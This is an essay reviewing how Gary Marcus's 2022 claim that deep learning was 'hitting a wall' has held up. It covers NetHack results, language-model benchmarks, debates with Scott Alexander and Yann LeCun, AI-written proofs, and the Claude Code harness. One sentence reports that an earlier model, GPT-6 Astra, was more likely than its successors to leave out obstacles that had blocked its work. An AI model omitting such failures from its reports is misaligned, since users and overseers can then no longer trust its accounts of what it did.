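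Symbolic entries finished first, then the hybrid, then the more purely neural entries. This order is awkward for the essay, which calls the contest a defeat for deep learning and then recommends hybrids. RAPH's lead over the rest of its category suggests that rules helped a neural network, but nothing in the result suggests the reverse. AutoAscend's developers thought a learned model for choosing actions in combat was a promising next step, but they hadn't built one.

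### Why did the hand-written programs win?

Marcus suspects that part of the answer is that NetHack has a new dungeon in every game, so a player can't memorise the layout and needs a "reasonably deep understanding" of the things in the game and how they relate. He writes that deep learning is good at filling in between examples it has seen but often does poorly on unfamiliar cases.

The networks had new dungeons in training too, which weakens this explanation. The company Kakao Brain, for example, trained each of the networks in its entry on 10 billion steps of play. The final games came from the same generator as the training games, so a new floor plan was not the sort of outlier that the Tesla met. The networks might still have failed to learn the abstract relationships Marcus has in mind.

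Hambro and colleagues instead emphasise that people who knew NetHack could write their knowledge into a symbolic program as a routine like "Find Minetown", but nobody had a good way to give the same knowledge to a network that learned by trial and error. Rewards were also sparse. A useful action might bring a reward only thousands of steps later, and the network then had to work out which action had led to it. The NetHack Challenge organisers add that the networks had difficulty remembering things that brought no immediate reward, whereas a symbolic program just stores them.

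The two accounts overlap. The organisers also mention long-term relationships within the game, which symbolic programs used well, and Marcus could say that one virtue of symbols is that they make knowledge easy to add. The best evidence for him is that both winning symbolic teams had meant to enter the neural category but switched because their symbolic methods were working much better. They often had extensive experience in machine learning, so they didn't win simply because they were good NetHack players facing good engineers who didn't know the game.

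Still, the contest doesn't show whether the neural entries lost because they were neural networks or because of how people trained them. Most of them built on one of two standard reinforcement-learning programs and learned from scratch, and none used the guides that human players read. AutoAscend differed from them in its knowledge, its memory and its method of choosing actions, so testing Marcus's explanation would require giving a network the same knowledge and memory and seeing whether it still lost. The time limit also favoured small, fast programs. A final submission had to play 4,096 games in about a day on a modest machine, or roughly 21 seconds per game, which ruled out anything like GPT-3.

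Many teams found that they could raise their median score by staying near the top of the dungeon and killing weak monsters, which protects a fragile character but can never win the game. RAPH seems to have done this, so some of AutoAscend's threefold lead may reflect how each team chose to collect points.

### Language models in the dungeon

Language models start with some of the knowledge the 2021 networks lacked, because their training data includes text about NetHack. At first this didn't help much. In 2024, the best model made about 1.5% progress in NetHack on BALROG, a set of six games that researchers introduced that year to test language models. In early 2026, BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page still listed a hand-coded symbolic program as the best NetHack player.

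As Epoch AI's *BALROG* page explains, these percentages are based on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level that a model reaches. BALROG converts those levels into the share of human games at the same point that went on to win, and ignores the in-game score that the 2021 contest used. A result of 25% therefore means that the model got about as far as people who win one time in four. It doesn't mean that the model finished a quarter of the game or would win a quarter of the time if it kept playing.

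In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a better memory by logging every observation and action and letting the model search the log with code. Their system's best single game reached 25.7%, against 20.6% for the best previously published game. They also let a model play five games in a row while keeping its log. With GPT-5.6, the best of the five games averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% for a similar agent without the log, and one series reached 40.8%. This supports the organisers' view that memory was a large part of the problem. However, all five games in a series used the same random seed, so the later results don't test how well a model plays in an unfamiliar dungeon.

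Hand-written code helps language models too, which is better evidence for hybrids than anything in the 2021 contest. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote 78 routines for jobs such as exploring and fighting, and let 14 models call on them instead of choosing every keystroke. Average progress, as measured by BALROG, rose from 0.69% to 1.98%, while the cost per game fell by 86%. GPT-5 reached the fourth level of the dungeon in 84% of games with the routines and 3% without them, but none of the models came close to winning.

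Comparing language models with AutoAscend requires the in-game score. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had six models play ten new games at a time and then revise their own notes and tools, without any change to their weights. Over 40 rounds, Claude Opus 5.5's mean score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000. The other five models ended below 2,000, and two of them got worse. AutoAscend, a 2021 program, may still score higher than Opus 5.5 in a typical game, even though Opus 5.5's figure is higher, because that figure is a mean and AutoAscend's is a median. A few very good games can pull a NetHack mean far above the median.

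| Player | What the number measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAscend (2021) | Median in-game score | About 5,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, after practice (2026) | Mean in-game score | About 6,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, without tools (2026) | BALROG progress, best of five games | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 with PRO-LONG (2026) | BALROG progress, best first game of ten series | 25.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra with its own tools (2026) | Games won | One, on the third attempt |

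The win in the last row came on 21 September 2026. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that GPT-6 Astra ascended as a dwarven Valkyrie on a public server after 37,140 turns, and links to the server's record of the game. Kenny found no earlier case of a language model doing this. In January he had expected that someone would need to design the model's tools very carefully, but Astra wrote all the tools itself, including code for the tedious parts of the game and files that served as its memory. Astra could also consult NetHack's source code.

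A neural network could win at NetHack once it had access to knowledge of the game and a reliable memory, which is consistent with the organisers' explanation. It also wrote and ran ordinary software to win, which fits Marcus's argument. We can't tell from one win whether the knowledge, the memory or the software mattered most.

It also doesn't show that Astra can win regularly. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, point out that the wins so far, by both AI and hand-coded programs, have been narrow, with lucky dungeons and easy roles. (Two hand-coded programs had beaten older versions of the game before the contest, one of them by predicting the game's random numbers.) Their company, Antithesis, sells software-testing tools, and its system finds a winning path in nearly 80% of dungeons within five minutes. But it does this by searching through possible ways to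 play, which is a different task from surviving one game with one life.

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of Marcus's claim about novelty than NetHack, because players have to discover the rules of its small games without a guide. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that deep learning does badly whenever it meets something new. Astra did it partly by writing out each game's rules in a symbolic shorthand. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", but added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

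## What did critics answer in 2022, and how have their answers held up?

The psychologist Paul Bloom recommended the Nautilus essay the day after it came out, calling it an "excellent discussion" of why intelligence requires symbol processing. But by Marcus's own count, hundreds of people on Twitter loved the essay and thousands hated it.

The best-known mockery came after OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, a network that draws pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, posted a DALL-E 2 picture of the essay's title, with the words garbled. Yann LeCun, Meta's AI chief, joked on Facebook that AI wasn't hitting a wall and neither were cars with AI-powered driving assistance. These accounts come from Marcus's *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary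 Marcus?* and his later articles. Marcus is also the only source for the claim that almost all of deep learning's elite turned on him.

Geoffrey Hinton gave a more useful answer on a podcast that June. According to techlife's *Gary Marcus Publicly Yells That Hinton And Musk*, he said that anyone who thinks deep learning has hit a wall should list what it can't do, and that five years later researchers could show it doing those things. Marcus had just published such a list as part of an offer to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. Musk didn't reply to the offer. The five tasks on the list were following a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning mathematicians' proofs into a form a computer can check. Marcus would lose if AI managed three of them.

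### Do stupid errors show a lack of understanding?

Much of the essay's case against language models consists of GPT-3's mistakes. Marcus and Ernest Davis gave it a story about a thirsty person with a bad cold who absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and is "now dead". Another team, testing GPT-3 for medical uses, posed as a suicidal patient and asked for advice, and GPT-3 recommended suicide. The chatbot Replika, which ran on GPT-3, generated the claim that Bill Gates had invented COVID-19. A newer OpenAI system, meant to reduce such problems, produced text citing unnamed experts on the benefits of eating a sock after meditating.

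The essay's evidence on arithmetic is more systematic. Yasaman Razeghi and three colleagues (2022) tested models whose training text was public, so they could count how often each number appeared in it. In some cases accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the rarest tenth. Someone who knows how to multiply does about as well with 23 as with 24, so the models probably hadn't learned the general rule. This is better evidence than the grape juice example because it helps explain why the errors happen. But the largest of these models had only 6 billion parameters, so the study couldn't show what bigger ones would do.

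In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander answered Marcus's wider writing on language models in *My Bet*, which describes a cycle: Marcus finds simple tasks that a model fails, someone builds a bigger model that can do them, and the sceptics move on to slightly harder tasks. Alexander took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and tried them on a newer version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking was. Of six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, the newer version got four and a half right. In its answer to the cranberry juice prompt, the person now took a sip to see whether grape juice had ruined the taste. Alexander also tried a similar example each time, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's own examples by hand.

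He thought the prompts caused some of the remaining errors. Given "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", GPT-3 continued with "Spanish". Americans writing in English rarely mention that they are fluent in it, so "Spanish" is a reasonable guess at the next word. When he instead asked for the first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 answered English.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed that the models had improved, but saw "zero qualitative change". He argued that fixing examples leaves the cause in place, because the models still have no internal model of the world and only match longer strings of words. He also passed on a good objection from Davis, that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the old models got wrong, so he couldn't detect any that had got worse. A model that answers at random and is right half the time would seem to have fixed half its failures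 if only those were retested. When Davis reran the full set of questions that he and Marcus had published in 2020, he found a more modest improvement, with some answers that had got worse.

Alexander then put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. The test was short and involved only one child, but it illustrates that a mind can make silly mistakes without missing some essential part. Five-year-olds grow into adults who reason better, and Alexander suspected that bigger networks might improve similarly. Marcus replied that copying human weaknesses is no achievement, since nobody would accept a machine as AGI because it was bad at arithmetic. That is true, but it doesn't answer Alexander's argument that networks might reason better as they get bigger.

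They never found a good way to settle the matter by testing GPT-4. Marcus offered to bet that, given unrestricted access, he and Davis would find lots of reasoning failures within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same, and Marcus soon called it a "sucker bet" himself. Alexander made five forecasts instead, to which Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, responded one by one:

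| Alexander's forecast | His odds | Marcus's response | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030, a much better language model based on deep learning, by Marcus's own admission | 97% | Agreed | Came true with GPT-4 |
| By 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Too vague, since a hybrid could count | Open |
| The first AGI will descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning | 90% | Too vague, for a similar reason | Open |
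| It will do so without a shift to the kind of hybrid Marcus wants | 66% | Bet against it, with 80% odds that AI will need symbols | Open |
| It will do so without any major new paradigm | 40% | Bet against it, with 90% odds on a new paradigm | Open |

Marcus also said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could answer subtle questions about novels and films. Nobody has built such a model, and this test may never take place, because developers have changed their methods as well as the size of their models.

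Image models gave a clearer result. In April 2022 Marcus tweeted that "compositionality *is* the wall", according to the wiki page *Gary Marcus*. Compositionality means that a phrase's meaning depends on its parts and how they fit together. Marcus reported in *Horse rides astronaut* that Google's Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse but failed in all four attempts at a horse riding an astronaut. Alexander bet a reader that image models would solve such problems within three years, and in July 2025 he announced that he had won, citing pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o. He had expected the winning model to be much bigger but otherwise basically the same, but GPT-4o makes images by a different method from DALL-E 2, so the improvement did not come from size alone.

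Marcus assessed the essay himself in March 2024 and found it "right on the money". He marked most of its claims "still true", including those about stupid errors, invented facts and the lack of genuine understanding. He would only update the examples and slightly soften the title, to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all of them. His marking was generous, because he quoted the essay almost line by line but left out two of the claims that were among the easiest to check. These were its suggestion that scaling was already reaching its limits and its reading of a Google paper, which he thought showed bigger models to be "no more trustworthy".

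### Must symbols be built in?

LeCun gave his considered reply in June 2022 in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, written with Browning. It lists earlier walls that neural networks were supposed to have hit. In the 1960s they couldn't handle certain simple functions, later they were too hard to train, and after that they needed too much hand-labelled data. Researchers got past each of these problems, so Browning and LeCun think they will get past the problem of symbolic reasoning too.

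These critics agree with Marcus that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols and that scaling up will not be enough. They dispute whether engineers have to build the ability in. On their view, people invented symbols to communicate and cooperate, and each person learns to use them through general learning abilities. A network could do the same with the right training. They argue that building in a separate symbolic module would force all reasoning through a bottleneck and might rule out solutions that no programmer would think of.

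Some of their description of Marcus is unfair. They write that he had argued that deep learning "is incapable of further progress". The essay doesn't say this, although its title and subtitle make it an easy mistake. Marcus replied in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that he thought deep learning on its own was the wrong tool for certain jobs, such as reasoning. They also write that, in his view, a system that starts without symbols will never have them. But in *The Algebraic Mind* he had called it unlikely, not impossible, that people learn to manipulate symbols.

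Marcus's main reply was that Browning and LeCun had confused how a system develops with how it works. He argued that a network that learns to manipulate symbols, and then uses both neural and symbolic mechanisms, is still a hybrid. The distinction is fair, but it concedes a lot. If ordinary training can produce the symbolic part, engineers who want hybrids can keep training networks, which is roughly what LeCun wanted them to do.

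Marcus also read too much into Browning and LeCun's essay. He called it a "monumental concession" because it accepted that AI needs symbol manipulation. But they wanted networks that use symbols correctly in the world, whatever happens inside them, and they could want that without expecting the networks to do anything like algebra internally.

Marcus had two arguments for building symbols into AI systems. The networks he studied in 2001 had failed to learn various kinds of symbol manipulation, and infants in his laboratory had picked up abstract patterns and applied them to new examples. The infant results are good evidence that people start life with something useful, but they don't show that a machine needs the same start, especially one that reads more text than any person could. The history of hybrid systems also supported Browning and LeCun, because researchers had worked on them since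 the 1980s without finding a definitive solution. Limited funding may be part of the reason. The journalist Karen Hao, whom Marcus quotes in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, writes that funding has gone almost exclusively to neural networks.

Marcus made the dispute easier to test by setting out three possibilities. A system may have symbol manipulation from the start, may be able to learn it, or may be unable to learn it even with suitable training. He put the deep learning systems of 2022 in the third group, and pointed out that Minerva, Google's best mathematical model at the time, still had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers.

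### Proofs and mistakes in 2026

Four years later, deep learning is hard to keep in that group. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step by fixed rules. The proofs come close to the last item on Marcus's list for Musk, though he asked for a system that could convert any proof in the literature.

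A long proof is one of the purest examples of symbol manipulation. The models couldn't have copied these proofs from their training text, because nobody had proved these results before, and the proof checker Lean confirmed that the proofs are correct. Browning and LeCun have turned out to be right that networks can learn to reason with symbols. Marcus can reply that Lean is itself symbolic, and that developers can use such checkers in training to reward correct proofs. But a checker only approves or rejects proofs, so the models still have to find them.

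Unreliability also matters unusually little in mathematics, because a model can fail a hundred times before it succeeds, as long as the checker catches every failure. Marcus made a related point in February 2025. He wrote that companies could generate huge amounts of verified training data for mathematics and coding, but doubted that this would work as well in the open-ended real world.

The evidence outside mathematics is more favourable to him. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 gave false answers to 33% of questions in a test about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. Those figures are old, but they show that a model can get better at reasoning while inventing more facts. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* said that in two tests the new models were less likely than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work,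 such as a missing file. The programmer Armin Ronacher found in July 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 made mistakes with one format for calling tools that none of the company's older models made, a kind of regression Davis had warned about.

So Marcus was right to expect that reliability would remain a problem. In 2022 he also took silly errors as a sign that the models had no real ability to reason. That inference has held up worse, because models that make silly errors now also prove theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades.

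### Does Claude Code vindicate hybrids?

Marcus now puts more weight on another argument, that the most successful AI systems have become hybrids. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a language model reads, edits and runs code on the user's computer. The ordinary software around the model is called a harness. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the company accidentally exposed the harness by including a debugging file in a routine update.

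In April 2026, Marcus wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the leak proved him right. He singled out a file called print.ts, which he described as the program's "kernel" and largely a big if-then conditional with 486 branch points. He argued that Anthropic had learned it couldn't trust a pure language model and had turned to classical symbolic AI. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. At a World Science Festival event, he said that most recent progress had come from things other than scaling and that the harness "is really symbolic AI".

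The file, print.ts, was a poor choice. *Inside Claude Code*, a guide to the leaked code, says that it runs the mode for use without an interactive screen, so most people's sessions would not go through it. But the rest of the harness is ordinary code too, so the argument doesn't depend on this file. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, says that this code, among other things, assembles the model's instructions, shows it a selection of 43 tools, and works out which tool calls can safely run at the same time. This work is useful but mostly administrative, and the model still has to work out how to fix the bug.

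*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also provides some direct evidence on how much the harness contributes. Claude Opus 5 attempted 45 hard tasks through Claude Code in its normal setup and in three separate altered settings: without its file-editing tools, without its shell (which runs commands), and with a release that was a year older. In each altered setting, the number of tasks it passed was within one of its total in the normal setup, and the old release changed only the cost. A test of 45 tasks could miss a moderate effect, and the model always had some harness, without which it couldn't have edited a file. Still, if symbolic code were the main reason for Claude Code's recent improvement, a year's worth of changes to that code should have made a visible difference. Hand-written routines helped language models more than this in NetHack, so how much such code helps probably depends on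 the task.

When Marcus made a similar argument about OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, critics on Hacker News raised a different objection. One accused him of having said for years that language models were the wrong approach, then retreating to the much weaker claim that a language model with a code interpreter counts as neurosymbolic. Another wrote that the interpreter isn't part of the machine that learns, and that people don't become symbolic by using Python. Browning and LeCun had dismissed a version of this issue as "semantics" in 2022, when they discussed whether the code needed to run a neural network makes it a hybrid.

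The essay's wording is broad enough to include Claude Code. It describes hybrids as models that "incorporate elements of both deep learning and symbol-manipulation", and one of its examples is Google Search, which combines the two only loosely. The first commenter's accusation that Marcus invented a loose definition in 2026 to suit the facts is therefore partly unfair, because his definition was already loose in 2022.

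But Marcus promised more from hybrids than Claude Code delivers. Hybrids were supposed to draw on the world's knowledge in symbolic form, make AI less of a black box, and be "stronger and more reliable" than their parts. Claude Code's knowledge of programming is nearly all in the network, which is as opaque as ever. The harness can check the model's work by running tests, which does make Claude Code more reliable, but the model often chooses which tests to run and how to interpret the results.

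Specialists in hybrid systems have reached a similar view. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) counts language models with tools as increasingly neurosymbolic, but calls the way they choose tools and combine the results "often brittle". *Position* (2026), which argues for closer integration, accepts tool use as a valid form of it but calls current versions "unprincipled". It lists three ways they fail: the model answers without calling the tool, translates the problem incorrectly, or ignores an unexpected result. Marcus originally wanted symbols because a symbolic rule works on any input, but that guarantee is lost if a network can skip the rule. *Position* proposes letting formal conditions trigger the tool and treating the tool's output as final.

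Marcus doesn't think Claude Code is the finished product. He calls its symbolic code "a mess", and in his follow-up, *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he describes the neurosymbolic approach as only a starting point.

 

That article also contains better evidence for hybrids in the essay's stronger sense. Marcus reports that Timothy Duggan and colleagues built a hybrid for planning that used nearly a hundred times less energy than the system they compared it with, though he notes that they built it for one purpose.

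The definition also matters for Marcus's bet with Alexander, who forecast that AGI would arrive without people deliberately adding the kind of symbolic system Marcus has in mind. If the first AGI is a language model with a harness like Claude Code's, both could claim to have won.
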